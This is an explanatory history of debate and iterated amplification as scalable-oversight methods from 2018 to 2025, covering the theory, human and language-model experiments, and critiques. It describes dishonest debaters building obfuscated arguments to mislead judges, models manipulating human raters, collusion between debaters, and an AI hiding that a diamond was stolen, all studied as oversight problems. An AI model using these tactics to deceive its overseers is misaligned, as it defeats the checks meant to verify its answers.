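# How opinion on debate and amplification as alignment strategies shifted, 2018 to 2025

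## The two proposals and the case for them in 2018

Debate and iterated amplification are training methods for scalable oversight, which means supervising AI systems on tasks that people cannot judge without help. Researchers at OpenAI published both in 2018. In debate, two AI systems argue about an answer, and a judge decides which of them earns the reward. In iterated amplification, also called iterated distillation and amplification (IDA), a model learns to imitate a person who splits hard questions into parts and has copies of that model to help. Opinion of both methods has shifted several times since 2018, as results came in from experiments with people and then with language models, and as theorists reworked the original argument for debate.

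Debate and amplification address a limit of human feedback. When nobody can write a goal down as a formula, developers usually have people demonstrate the task or rate the model's attempts. Rating works for more tasks than demonstration, since a person who cannot do a backflip can still recognise a good one. But neither works for some tasks, and Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018), in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, give economic policy and the security of a large computer network as examples. Waiting years to see how a policy affects the economy is far too slow a way to train a model. Developers then use something they can measure instead, such as how satisfied users say they are, and a model that optimises this measure hard enough may learn to manipulate users into giving high ratings.

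### The debate game

A person who cannot find the flaw in an answer may still understand the flaw once somebody points it out. The criticism may itself be mistaken, so it needs a reply, and the reply may need another. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) turns this exchange into a game between two debaters. Both see a question and each states an answer, possibly the same one. They then take turns making short statements, up to a limit. A human judge reads the exchange and picks the debater who said the most useful true thing. One debater's win is the other's loss, so neither gains by letting the other's error pass.

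"AI safety via debate" illustrates the method with a question about where to go on vacation. Alice says Alaska. Bob says Bali, which sounds warmer, and the judge leans towards Bob. Alice points out that the judge's passport will not arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that the expedited service takes only two weeks. The debate ends when one side has nothing left to say that could change the judge's mind. The full case for an answer is an enormous tree of points and counterpoints, but the debate follows a single path through it. If both debaters are good enough to pick the most damaging reply at each step, an answer's survival along that path is evidence about the whole tree. Similarly, an amateur can tell which of two Go professionals is stronger by watching one game and counting the score.

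After training, nobody has to run the debate. A debate starts with the model's answer to the question, and a model that has learned to win will give an answer it can defend.

All of this depends on what Irving and colleagues call their central claim, that in this game it is harder to lie than to refute a lie. They say this is an empirical question and may be true in some settings but not others. If it is true, they hope both debaters will tell the truth as convincingly as they can at equilibrium, where neither can do better by changing strategy. They also hope that ordinary training can find such an equilibrium and that the resulting systems will be about as capable as ones built without safety measures. The last point matters because developers would probably not use a safe method that was much weaker than its rivals.

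### What a limited judge could settle in theory

The best-known argument for debate comes from complexity theory, the branch of computer science that sorts problems by the resources needed to solve them. Replace the human judge with a fast algorithm *H*. ("Fast" means that its running time grows only polynomially with the size of the question.) If *H* has to answer alone, it can handle the class of problems called P. If somebody hands it a proposed solution and it only has to check, it can handle NP, which includes puzzles whose solutions are hard to find and easy to verify. Now add an opponent. Alice wins if she has some statement *x* such that, whatever reply *y* Bob makes, the judge still sides with her:

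∃*x* ∀*y* *H*(*q*, *x*, *y*)

Each further round adds another "there is" or "for all" to the formula and lets the judge settle a harder class of problems. If the number of rounds can grow polynomially with the size of the question, the judge can settle any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long the calculation takes. The proof takes only a line or two because, by a standard theorem, every problem in PSPACE can be written as such an alternating formula.

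Irving and colleagues show how debate works with an example about counting the primes below 2^20 (1,048,576). The true count is 82,025, but Alice claims 82,026. She must also say how many are in the lower half of the range. If she gives the correct figure, 43,390, her total implies 38,636 in the upper half, where there are really 38,635. Her opponent, Bob, says that the upper half is wrong. Alice must then split that half in two and give a count for each part, and at least one of those counts must be false. After 20 halvings, the disputed range holds a single number, which Alice says is prime and Bob says is not, and the judge checks it. The judge has done about 20 additions and one primality test instead of a million tests. If Alice had given the true counts, Bob could not have identified a false one.

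The judge has little work to do because the debaters do most of it. At every step Bob has to know which half contains the false count, so he has to be able to count the primes in each half himself. That is easy for 20-bit numbers but infeasible for numbers of several hundred bits. The theorem avoids this problem by assuming that the debaters have unlimited computing power. It also assumes that the judge, though limited, never makes a mistake. Irving and colleagues list both assumptions as simplifications for later theory to remove, and they call the complexity results only analogies. The obfuscated-arguments problem, described in 2020, arises when the first assumption fails, because a debater with limited computing power may know that a conclusion is false and still be unable to find the false step.

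### Iterated amplification

In amplification the person does the splitting. Christiano and colleagues write *H* for the human expert (the same letter as the judge above, in a different role), *X* for the model, and Amplify^H(*X*) for the two working together. One round of training goes like this:

1. The human receives a question, say which of two designs for a city's transit system is better, and asks a first subquestion, such as which would cost less.
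2. A copy of *X* answers it. The human reads the answer and asks the next subquestion, for a fixed number of turns.
3. The human combines the subanswers into an answer to the original question.
4. *X* trains on the pair of question and final answer, so that it learns to give in one step what the human and several copies of *X* produced together.

Then the cycle repeats with the improved *X* as the helper. At first *X* answers at random and doesn't help the human. It then learns the simple answers that the human can give alone. These help the human answer slightly harder questions, which *X* learns in turn. To save human time, a second model learns to imitate how the human writes subquestions and combines the answers, and it produces most of the training data. If everything goes well, *X* eventually approximates what an exponentially large team of copies of the human would have said.

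The scheme depends on the factored cognition hypothesis, the claim that hard questions can be answered by splitting them into steps that a person can understand. Christiano and colleagues argue that each round requires less than this suggests. The split does not have to be efficient, because ten copies that do 10% better than one copy still give *X* something to learn from. The copies can work one after another, and they have no office politics. The researchers also cite human organisations, which outperform individuals despite their frictions. That is reasonable evidence that splitting often helps, but much weaker evidence that it keeps helping, round after round, up to questions no person could answer.

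Irving came to debate through amplification. In an interview for the Future of Life Institute, *AI Alignment through Debate with Geoffrey Irving* (2019), he explained that he had been picturing a module to explain an AI's answers, then another to explain the explanations, and so on indefinitely. AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, gave him the idea of having each module look for flaws in the one before. That turned the stack into a two-player game, which machine learning was good at. In theory, debate and amplification can solve the same class of problems, because the complexity class PSPACE can be defined by either adversarial games or recursion.

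In practice, the two proposals differ in who chooses what to examine. In amplification, the human has to think of the right subquestion. Irving's example was a panel assessing a job applicant whose name sounds black. If bias affects each panellist's judgement and nobody thinks to ask about it, no subquestion will reveal it, but a debater who stands to win by raising it probably will. Debates can also be shorter. If the judge can compare pairs, two steps are enough to find the best vacation spot, while an amplification tree has to deepen as the list of places grows. Amplification's offsetting advantage is that an independent copy answers each subquestion, with no earlier position to defend.

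### The first experiments

Language models in 2018 were too weak to hold a debate, so Irving and colleagues tested debate on images. Their judge was a small neural network trained to recognise handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset using only a few pixels of each image. When the pixels were chosen at random, it named the right digit 59.4% of the time with six pixels and 48.2% with four. In the debate, two players could see the whole image. One had to argue for the true digit and the other for a false one. Each announced a digit, and then they took turns revealing pixels to the judge. They could not lie about a pixel, but they could choose misleading ones. The honest player won on 88.9% of images with six pixels and 85.2% with four.

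These are the figures people usually quote, but they somewhat overstate the benefit of debate. On random pixels the judge chose among ten digits, while in the debate it chose only between the two that the players had announced. The scoring partly offset this, because the researchers played out all nine possible lies for each image and counted it as a loss for honesty if any of them worked. A fairer comparison comes from a variant in which the liar announced nothing and won whenever the judge's top choice among all ten digits was wrong.

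| | Random pixels | Debate, liar free to adapt | Debate, liar commits to a digit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 pixels | 59.4% | 74.4% | 88.9% |
| 4 pixels | 48.2% | 59.7% | 85.2% |

Debate still helped when the liar didn't have to commit in advance, but by 15 and 11.5 points instead of 29.5 and 37. The players were search programs that had not learned to debate. They could consult the judge freely and try out 10,000 continuations before each move, which comes close to the theorem's ideal debaters. The experiment did not include limited debaters, human judges or false statements. People at OpenAI also played a version by hand, arguing over whether a hidden photograph showed a cat or a dog. The honest side usually won, but they ran no formal trial.

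Christiano and colleagues tested amplification on five toy problems. One was to track an item through repeats of the same shuffle of 64 items. The question of where the item is after 40 shuffles can be split into where it is after 20 and where an item starting from there would be after 20 more. The other problems were evaluating a chain of variable assignments, adding up a function over a pattern of inputs, finding the shortest path in a network and finding the root of a tree. A hand-coded algorithm supplied the subquestions in place of a human. The model learned all five tasks almost as fast as a model trained directly on the correct answers, but used about twice the computation per question. It needed between 6,000 and 24,000 demonstrations of how to split a question, while direct training needed tens of millions of worked examples.

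The experiments showed that a model can learn from a target made partly of its own answers without training becoming unstable, which was not obvious beforehand. They did not test the factored cognition hypothesis, because the researchers chose problems that they already knew how to split. Christiano and colleagues acknowledged that the experiments gave no evidence about whether people can break down interesting real questions.

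### How confident the authors were

OpenAI's public announcements of the two proposals were hopeful and rather careful. In *AI safety via debate* (2018), OpenAI said it believed that debate "or a similar approach" could eventually help train systems to do far more than people can while keeping to human preferences. In *Learning complex goals with iterated amplification* (2018), it said that amplification was in its very early stages and that it was publishing so soon because the idea showed promise as a scalable approach to safety.

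"AI safety via debate" gives more space to worries than to reasons for optimism. The reasons for optimism are that debaters can win by admitting ignorance and showing that it is justified, that no one has to argue for a falsehood, and that self-play had already produced superhuman game players. One worry is that people may believe whatever they want to believe. A judge may also lose the thread of a long debate even if each step is clear. Training might go in circles, with both debaters becoming honest and forgetting how to expose lies for lack of practice, so that the first one to lie again wins. The paper also concedes that training a superhuman AI to be convincing sounds dangerous, but argues that the obvious fix, rewarding both debaters when both seem honest, is worse because it invites them to collude.

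By March 2019 Irving was more optimistic about debate than about amplification. He was optimistic about debate mainly because a debater can choose any objection at each turn, so short debates cover a great deal of territory. But he added that real debaters "will not be infinitely strong". If one debater says there are no black swans and there is exactly one in the world, the other has to be able to find it. The most important reason for concern, he told the Future of Life Institute, was that human judges are flawed, and only trials with people would show how much that mattered. He had already seen this problem in an informal debate about quantum computing, in which he argued the true side. The judge misunderstood the question early on, nobody noticed, and the honest position became much harder to defend. He said he could offer no great argument for optimism about amplification.

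Christiano was the more hopeful of the two about amplification. In August 2019, in AI Impacts' *Conversation with Paul Christiano*, he put at least a one-in-three chance on researchers solving the alignment problem completely on paper, before anyone builds the dangerous systems. He warned that all his numbers were made up and would come out differently if someone asked again. He also doubted that the eventual algorithm would look anything like the amplification procedure one could write down at the time, so later failures of particular schemes count against his position less than they may seem to.

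### Early doubts

Wei Dai, a cryptographer who writes on AI alignment, liked the debate paper but thought it left the overall difficulty of alignment unchanged. In May 2018 he judged debate about as hard to get working as amplification, and expected the two to succeed or fail together because they face many of the same problems. If he was right, having a second proposal gave much less protection against the failure of the first than it appeared to. He also worried, for example, that short debates favour answers with short defences. Debaters arguing over a piece of software might optimise it for speed and size, which are easy to argue about, and neglect good design. He had a further worry about conclusions that rest on many weak pieces of evidence. Even a well-calibrated debater will be overconfident about some of the evidence, and an opponent can look for the worst case and attack only that.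 Irving accepted the first point, adding that one could equally call it a bias towards answers we can be confident of. Christiano thought some mechanism could probably fix the second problem.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on the risks of advanced AI, raised a more basic objection to amplification in 2018. He argued that combining good parts does not make the whole good. He described a long chain of workers who each serve for one day, starting with arithmetic and able to learn algebra by evening, and asked how they could invent an advanced method for training neural networks that requires calculus to understand. If they managed it, they would have to be passing around symbols for a computation that none of them understood, so their good intentions would not control what it did. He also objected to relying on imitation.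 He found it a really interesting idea that a perfect copy of a decent person would be as decent as the original, but argued that a system able to make such a copy would already be dangerously powerful, and that an imperfect copy might lose that decency. His criticism extended to debate, since he held that written argument leaves out much of what makes people intelligent, such as the feel for Go that comes only from playing it. Irving conceded something close to this in 2019, when he said that debate had no good way yet to use hunches, such as a feeling that it will rain tomorrow.

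Christiano replied that he had never claimed that aligned parts add up to an aligned whole. He argued that systems go wrong because some process inside them optimises for the wrong thing. His plan was to start with weak agents that don't do this, combine them in ways that don't introduce the problem, and repeat. He agreed that he could not count on perfect imitation. He meant to rely on stronger systems inspecting weaker ones, and on new techniques for preventing rare but catastrophic failures. He said that if either proved impossible, he would be largely convinced that his approach was doomed.

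A year later the two sides were no closer to agreement. Christiano told AI Impacts that MIRI thought amplification had merely "pushed around the core difficulty", and that he did not accept MIRI's picture of that difficulty. He wanted to see an actual obstruction, and thought a few failed attempts on a young problem were poor evidence of one. He also took some of the blame for not stating his own case clearly enough. In the 2018 exchange, he had said he thought his real disagreement with Yudkowsky was about whether intellectual work can be broken into pieces, and had proposed that they find simple tasks on which their intuitions differed and test them.

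## Why Barnes and Christiano lowered their expectations, 2019 to 2021

In the second half of 2019, OpenAI researcher Elizabeth Barnes worked with Christiano, Irving and Long Ouyang to run debates between people. Someone who knew physics stood in for the advanced AI, and someone who didn't acted as the judge. If lay judges can't get correct answers from experts by having them debate, then rewarding a superhuman model for persuading such judges will probably go wrong too.

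Barnes, Christiano and colleagues set a demanding standard in *Writeup* (2020), requiring judges to pick the right answer more than 90% of the time after at most ten minutes with the debate. The questions came from *Thinking Physics*, a book of short, tricky problems that need little mathematics. One asks what happens to the water level when a floating ice cube with a large air bubble in it melts (it stays the same). One debater honestly defended the correct answer, while the other defended a clearly worse answer by any means available.

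### Rules against evasion and ambiguity

The first debates were free exchanges of short messages, and the judges were online workers who tended to rush. Smart, motivated judges who spent about an hour on a debate and could question the debaters still did not reliably find the truth. The honest debater was supposed to steer the argument towards the flaw in the other side's case, but the dishonest debater took over the conversation by pretending not to understand a question and asking another one in return.

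So the team added structure. Each debater set out a few claims, the other side objected, and one disputed claim became the subject of the next round. The judge decided the whole debate based on the last and narrowest round.

This led to a different trick, using one term in two senses. In one debate the dishonest side argued that when air escapes from a floating iceberg, the iceberg sinks lower and displaces more water, so the tub overflows. "The iceberg" can mean the ice alone or the ice with the air inside it. The ice alone does displace more water, but that doesn't make the tub overflow. The tub would overflow if the ice and air together displaced more, but they don't. The dishonest debater used whichever meaning suited the point under attack, and the honest one had 250 characters to explain the switch.

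The team's answer was cross-examination, in which a debater can question a copy of the opponent saved when the opponent made the statement. The copy has no record of which part of the argument was disputed later, so it can't choose the convenient meaning. If its answers are consistent, the honest debater attacks whichever step is false under that meaning. If repeated questioning produces contradictory answers, the honest debater shows them to the judge. In the idealised theory, this rule extends the problems debate can solve from PSPACE to NEXP, which includes problems whose solutions take exponentially long to check. Human debaters can't be copied, so they agreed to go back and replay a round when an answer surprised the other side.

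The researchers added more rules in 2020. Debaters gave up a small part of their score to choose the next subject, which discouraged stalling. The researchers also changed the scoring, because counting wins rewards overconfidence. If an event has a 98% chance of happening, a debater who claims 99.99% will look better than an honest opponent 98 times out of 100. Finally, they accepted only judges who answered all five critical-reasoning questions correctly and got at least one easy physics problem wrong, so that the judges were careful but still needed the debate.

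### The error nobody can find

All of these changes left one problem unsolved. In December 2020, Barnes and Christiano reported in *Debate update* that a dishonest debater can often build an argument that both sides know is wrong, although neither can say where the error is. They called this the obfuscated-arguments problem.

Barnes had run into this problem in 2019 while playing both sides of a debate about how far water squirts from two pipes. She was sure that, without friction, the distances had to be equal, since otherwise one could build a perpetual-motion machine. But she could also use Bernoulli's principle, which relates the speed of a fluid to its pressure, to argue that one pipe squirts further, and she couldn't find the mistake. A judge might well prefer the perpetual-motion argument, but only by weighing two large arguments against each other, which debate was supposed to make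 unnecessary.

A formal version shows how to make such arguments on demand. Suppose a debater has to defend a false claim *F*. The debater picks a statement *A* that both sides think is about as likely to be true as false, and makes two claims:

1. *A*
2. *A* ⇒ *F* (if *A*, then *F*)

Together these imply *F*, so one of them must be false. It is the first if *A* is false and the second if *A* is true, but neither debater knows which. Under challenge, the debater repeats the trick. To defend any claim *X*, pick another uncertain statement *B* and claim:

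1. *B* ⇒ *X*
2. (*B* ⇒ *X*) ⇒ *X*

If *X* is true, both of these claims are true. If *X* is false, exactly one of them is false, and which one depends on *B*, so each further level doubles the number of claims but still leaves exactly one false. After ten levels there are 1,024 final claims, of which 1,023 are true. A judge who checks one at random finds the false one about 0.1% of the time. An honest debater who has to guess the right branch at each of the ten levels does no better.

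The debater looks for a relevant claim that is probably true if the answer is right and has about an even chance of being true if the answer is wrong. After enough repetitions, the debater is either defending something true or has collected enough useful false claims to support almost anything.

The judge can't reject arguments just for being long, because honest ones can be long too. An expert may reach an answer quickly by intuition but need many small steps to explain it to a layperson. Barnes and Christiano filled in less than half of the tree for two honest arguments about the physics problems, and each already had around 30 claims. For the honest side to win, the judge often needed to be at least 99% sure of a single step. Even a judge who is 99.9% sure of each of 1,024 independent steps should put only about a 36% chance on all of them being true. The dishonest debater can then say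 that a sound argument must contain a mistake somewhere. Whether or not the argument is sound, the judge sees one debater who trusts a complicated argument and another who doubts it but cannot point to an error.

Barnes and Christiano also give an example from cryptography using RSA-2048, a published number with two enormous prime factors that are very hard to find. The honest debater shows that it has factors by running a primality test and proving that the test works. The dishonest debater picks a number *X* and claims that RSA-2048 has no prime factor below *X* and none above it. One of these claims is false, but identifying which requires learning where the factors lie. Barnes and Christiano meant this only as an illustration and did not expect it to defeat debate in practice. The honest debater could probably convince the judge that checking the proof is much easier than finding the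 factors, so failing to find a mistake in the proof is stronger evidence than failing to find a factor, whereas the judge had no such clue in the physics arguments.

The problem also affects the 2018 example of counting primes. Suppose both debaters know the total but can only estimate the count in a large part of the range. The dishonest debater inflates the total slightly and spreads the excess across both halves, where the estimates are too uncertain to reveal it. The honest debater has to guess which half to challenge. After enough halvings, the range is small enough to count exactly, but the dishonest debater's figure for that range is probably correct.

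### What they gave up

Barnes and Christiano had hoped that debate could check any conclusion supported by an argument made of understandable steps, even if the argument was exponentially long. They expected debaters to have limited computing power, but thought a model's own compressed way of understanding a problem might lead it to a flaw in the argument without searching every step. They now called this hope "overly optimistic".

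With limited debaters, Barnes and Christiano would trust only conclusions that those debaters had the computing power to verify. In complexity theory, this meant retreating from PSPACE to MA, the class of problems where a judge uses random numbers to check a complete written proof of manageable length. The loss is large because a model trained to imitate a human checker can read the whole of such an argument, which leaves much less need for debate. Debate could still handle arguments too long for an unaided person, as well as arguments that remain correct unless they contain many errors, since random checks would find some of those errors. (Prover-estimator debate, a protocol from 2025, relies on a related kind of robustness.) But they believed that many important decisions have no justification that is short or robust enough.

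Irving and others had raised the theoretical worry years earlier that the best move in a debate might be too hard to compute. Barnes and Christiano claimed only to have noticed how easily people could create such situations in ordinary language, and how much these situations looked like honest argument.

The evidence for this was suggestive but thin. In April 2021 Barnes told Daniel Filan, who hosts a podcast on AI alignment, that "experiments" was a slightly strong word for what the team had done. They had written a number of these arguments, looked them over and concluded that a person could get good at producing them. They had not shown this robustly, and she didn't think other people should necessarily believe it. A reader asked whether the team had checked if other experts could find the flaws in the arguments, and Barnes replied that they had not done so systematically. Still, she believed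 the problem made debate "significantly less powerful than we were hoping" and that no further change to the rules would fix it. By then she had stopped working on debate.

### Ngo's case for debate

Richard Ngo, another alignment researcher, instead became more optimistic about debate. In January 2021 he wrote that it was probably the most exciting existing direction in safety research, and that this was a significant shift from his first impression. He had originally thought debate impractical because human debates often fail to reach the truth. The comparison with a game of Go helped change his mind.

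The physics results didn't discourage Ngo much. The problems are counterintuitive enough to confuse people with doctorates in physics, so a failure to spot the flaw may reflect the debaters' limited knowledge more than a limit of debate. Top physicists might learn to refute these arguments after a few weeks of practice. The debaters also couldn't settle a point by testing a prediction, which he thought had done far more for human knowledge than argument alone.

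He also thought that OpenAI's team was asking too much. The team wanted to access everything a model knows, but people can't explain everything they know even when they are trying to help. Reliable access to part of a model's knowledge would be valuable, and spotting a catastrophe should be easier than settling every subtle question. The physics results do little to weaken this more modest hope. They are strong evidence against debate only if the dangerous cases are also the ones where the flaw is hard to find.

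Yudkowsky replied that people's ability to recognise good arguments evolved to withstand persuasion by other people, and will fail when a much stronger system searches for whatever persuades them. This objection doesn't depend on obfuscated arguments. Barnes agreed that the problem was real, but thought better rules could fix many of the failures people first think of.

### The same limit in amplification

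Amplification has a version of the same problem, even though it has no opponent who can hide an error. The person, or the model imitating the person, may split a question into subquestions that the model doesn't know how to answer. Barnes explained in reply to a reader that such a split can look just like one that leads to the right answer, and that sometimes the only way to tell them apart is to unpack the entire tree. So the tree can still be far too big for the human overseer to inspect, but its useful size depends on what the model can do.

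Christiano's doubts about amplification came before the human debates. In comments on *My research methodology* (2021), he wrote that until mid-2017 he thought it plausible that something like amplification would work without too many big changes. By early 2018, before OpenAI had published either proposal, he thought it needed more fundamental extra ingredients. He added that he should have foreseen the trouble with very large trees, but that there were too many possibly broken parts to give each one enough attention.

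Debate and amplification lacked a way to handle knowledge that comes from data. In a December 2021 interview with Filan, Christiano gave the example of the Eiffel Tower's height. Splitting that question into simpler ones will never produce the answer, because somebody has to go and look. A neural network learns huge numbers of such facts in training, along with hunches that it has no argument for. In a debate, a model could defend a hunch only by going back through the training data to show how often it had worked.

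*Inaccessible Information* (Christiano, 2020) describes a model that predicts what a woman called Alice will say next. The model may represent her thoughts in detail, but people can check only its predictions about her words. Christiano wrote that he didn't find it very plausible that amplification or debate could be a scalable solution on its own, since a powerful model would eventually have knowledge of this kind that neither method brings out. He also wrote, however, that the essay did not reflect any growing pessimism about amplification. When Wei Dai asked him about this in 2021, he said he had meant to clarify hard cases he had already described about a year and a half earlier.

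### Christiano's search for the missing piece

His first attempt to fill the gap was imitative generalization, which Barnes explained with photographs of dogs. If every husky in the training photos stands on snow, a network may learn that snow means husky, and then fail on a husky standing on grass. Imitative generalization instead searches for written instructions that lead people to label the training photos correctly and that people find reasonable before seeing the results. People would reject "snow means husky" as unreasonable, even though it gives the right labels for the training photos. People then use the best instructions to label new photos, and a model learns from those labels.

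For harder tasks the instructions would become a vast reference manual, and people would need amplification or debate to evaluate it, so the new method still included the old ones. But neither Barnes nor Christiano had a practical version. A network with a billion parameters can hold knowledge that is very hard to search for in the form of text. Even a person with a perfect simulation of every atom in a room might not know which atoms made up a human being.

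By then Christiano had left OpenAI, and he later founded the Alignment Research Center. In *AMA* (2021), he said he left largely because he wanted to do more conceptual and theoretical work. He denied that he had returned to theory because he now believed the algorithms weren't ready.

Christiano's method was to propose a way of training an AI and then look for any plausible story in which it produces a system that deceives people and resists correction. If he found even one, he revised the proposal. This is a much harder test than asking whether a method will probably work, and he presented it as a choice of research strategy. He thought it let him move faster, because inventing one failure is easier than predicting how real networks behave. He put the chance of finding a method that passed at 25 to 50%, which he thought was high enough to make the search worth trying. He said Irving had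 never been as worried as he was about amplification's gaps, partly because Irving wanted something good enough to work in practice.

In December 2021 this approach led to the problem of eliciting latent knowledge (ELK). In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) imagine an AI that guards a diamond in a vault. The AI predicts what a camera will show after each possible plan, and people choose the plan whose video looks best. A thief could take the diamond and leave a picture of it in front of the camera. If the AI predicts that video correctly, in some sense it knows the diamond is gone. ELK is the problem of training the AI to tell people this.

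The obvious method is to train the model on questions that people can answer with confidence. It might learn to report the information it has, but it might equally learn to predict what a person would say after watching the video. Both strategies give the same answers in training, and their answers differ only when the thief's trick is too clever for people to notice.

Christiano and colleagues then consider whether debate or amplification would help, assuming that both work as well as anyone could hope and that honest AI assistants teach people as much science as they can. But the vault's AI learned by adjusting billions of numbers to fit its data, and gaining some kinds of knowledge this way may take far less computation than learning them in a form that people can follow. With a similar amount of computation, the AI might still have learned a trick that its well-taught overseers hadn't.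 Imitative generalization might close that gap by finding a better model of the world for people to use, but the best model might have no concept that corresponds to "diamond". People could then make excellent predictions with it and still be unable to say whether the diamond was safe.

This explains why Christiano moved to ELK. He had spent time on the possible obstacles to debate and amplification, and thought the most severe were those that would remain even if both methods succeeded. The argument doesn't show that the methods fail at what they were designed to do, or that real networks will contain knowledge this alien.

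By November 2021, Christiano had narrowed what he expected amplification to do, but he had not given up on it. When a reader asked that month whether iterated amplification was still being pursued as an alignment paradigm, he replied that it was still "a plausible algorithm to use for training superhuman ML systems", though nobody had fully worked it out. He listed its limits, including the one from obfuscated arguments, and described imitative generalization as continuous with it and resting on very similar assumptions.

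### What became of amplification

Amplification nevertheless faded as a separate programme. Ought, a nonprofit that had run factored cognition experiments with people, turned to building Elicit, a research assistant that uses language models to find and summarise papers. In 2021, OpenAI applied the idea to summarising books, which are easy to split because they already come in pieces. A model summarised short passages, then summarised the summaries, and continued until it had one summary of the whole book. People could judge each step without reading everything, but most of the final summaries were still clearly worse than human ones.

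In 2022, John Wentworth, an independent alignment researcher, argued that people are bad at splitting hard problems into parts that others can solve separately. This objection is more fundamental than the obfuscated-arguments problem. Barnes and Christiano thought it plausible that a long argument made of understandable steps could support much of what a model has learned, and mainly doubted that anyone could check it. If Wentworth is right, people often can't even produce a useful argument of that kind.

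## What experiments with language models changed

By 2022 language models could argue fluently, so researchers could test debate with written arguments instead of image pixels. Developers were also training assistants on people's ratings by then, and they needed help judging what the assistants wrote.

Jan Leike, who led alignment research at OpenAI, hoped that models would help people judge AI output. In 2022 his team trained models to write critiques of summaries, which helped people find flaws they had missed. That December he argued that checking an answer is generally easier than producing it, and that OpenAI needed only an AI aligned well enough to do alignment research that people could check, not a method that would work for every future system. His hope didn't depend on debate in particular. In 2018 he had proposed a related method, recursive reward modelling, in which models help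 people evaluate other models.

Samuel Bowman, a researcher at New York University (NYU) and Anthropic, put more weight on debate. In a talk to alignment researchers, *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness*, Bowman (2023) said he wanted to get reliable answers from language models to factual questions that no person could otherwise answer. Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022) had found in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* that people who chatted with an unreliable assistant did substantially better than either did alone, which suggested that researchers could start on this with the models they had.

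Bowman's version of debate gave up part of the 2018 plan. Irving and colleagues wanted the judge to check one disputed step, but Bowman's judge reads the whole exchange and can leave the question undecided. Ansh Radhakrishnan, who ran Anthropic's experiments on this version, explained in *Anthropic Fall 2023 Debate Progress Update* (2023) that the option not to decide was meant to lessen the obfuscated-arguments problem. The change also means that debate can no longer settle a question whose full justification is too long for a person to follow.

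### Questions about a hidden story

Bowman's group at NYU worked with QuALITY, a set of multiple-choice questions about stories that take 20 to 45 minutes to read. In its first two studies, people wrote the arguments, and neither study found a benefit. In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) paid freelancers to argue for a right or a wrong answer, with a bonus whenever a judge chose their side. Then 194 online workers had 90 seconds with the story to choose between the two answers. They did best when they saw the quotations the freelancers had chosen but not the arguments.

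In a follow-up, *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions*, Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) added a round of counter-arguments and gave a more carefully chosen group of judges up to five minutes. The judges were right 74.8% of the time with only the story and the quotations, 72.8% with arguments, and 72.2% with counter-arguments as well. The drop was too small to be statistically significant. The team, which included Bowman, concluded that debate was not a helpful format for reading comprehension but might still help with highly technical tasks.

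A year later the group changed much of the procedure and got a better result on the same set of questions. Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) recruited mostly members of NYU's competitive debate team for *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*. The judges saw only short quotations from the story, which software had verified. They could question the debaters and keep a debate going for a small penalty. They learned the right answer afterwards, so they improved with practice.

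The study also introduced consultancy, which became the usual baseline for debate. In consultancy, one expert argues for an answer with no opponent, and the experimenters assign that expert the wrong answer half the time. Michael and colleagues meant this to represent the worst case of training on human ratings, in which a model learns to defend whatever people will accept.

Judges were right in 84% of human debates and 74% of human consultancies, and the debates were about a third shorter. The difference in accuracy was barely statistically significant (*p* = 0.04), and the comparison was not fully controlled because the team added consultancy partway through the study. When GPT-4 replaced the human experts, debate did no better than consultancy (78% against 80%). GPT-4 repeated quotations and rarely engaged with its opponent. Dishonest GPT-4 consultants also fooled the judge only 13% of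 the time, compared with 40% for dishonest human consultants.

Michael and colleagues found that more skilled experts made debate more accurate and consultancy less accurate. They saw this trend as promising because debate is meant for increasingly strong models. But the trend rests on comparing one group of people with one model.

This result does seem to have shifted Bowman's view. In December 2023 he told the workshop that "it seems like this protocol basically works". But he found 84% accuracy after months of practice somewhat worrying, because judges still confidently chose the wrong answer on 6 or 7% of questions. His largest remaining doubt was whether people have blind spots that no amount of training removes, in which case, he said, "none of this works".

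### Models as debaters and judges

Radhakrishnan's experiments at Anthropic used versions of Claude 2 instead of people as both debaters and judge. Earlier attempts there had failed because models didn't engage with their opponents, so each debater wrote a single opening argument without seeing the other side's. The debaters trained to win, while the judge trained on the correct answers. After 50 training steps, the judge's accuracy on new questions had risen from 73.1% to 77.7%, while a judge that saw no arguments stayed near 67%.

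Since the judge was learning too, this doesn't show that better debaters made it more accurate. Radhakrishnan looked for that effect directly and found no strong sign of it. He attributed this to the limits of current models and thought the protocol showed promise "in a simple and constrained setting".

Stronger evidence came in February 2024 from *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*. Khan, Hughes and colleagues used GPT-4 Turbo for both debaters, generated 16 versions of each argument and kept the one that another model rated most persuasive. They tested both model and human judges.

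| Debaters or consultants | Judges | Judge alone | Consultancy | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People (Michael and colleagues) | People | about 50% | 74% | 84% |
| GPT-4 (Michael and colleagues) | People | about 50% | 80% | 78% |
| GPT-4 Turbo (Khan and colleagues) | Models | 48% | 54% | 76% |
| GPT-4 Turbo (Khan and colleagues) | People | 60% | 78% | 88% |

The 88% is close to the 90% that Barnes and Christiano had required of their physics debates, but it came from a task where software could check the evidence. Khan and colleagues also varied how persuasive the experts were. More persuasive debaters made the judge more accurate, because persuasion helped the side with the right answer more, whereas more persuasive consultants made the judge less accurate. This was the first good evidence from language models for the central claim of 2018, that it is harder to lie than to refute a lie.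 Khan and colleagues called the result encouraging, but weak evidence about what would happen under ideal play.

### What hiding the text leaves out

Researchers can't easily test debate on questions that nobody can answer, because they need to know the right answers to score the judge. Instead, they can give the debaters a story and hide it from the judge, which makes the debaters experts on something the judge knows nothing about. Because the story is fiction, the judge can't rely on general knowledge.

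A judge who lacks a text is missing information, while a person supervising a much stronger AI may have all the information and still be unable to follow the reasoning. Quotations can supply missing information, but there may be nothing to quote that would help someone follow the reasoning. Khan and colleagues acknowledged that without verified quotations, a dishonest debater could invent a different story and the judge would have no way to tell.

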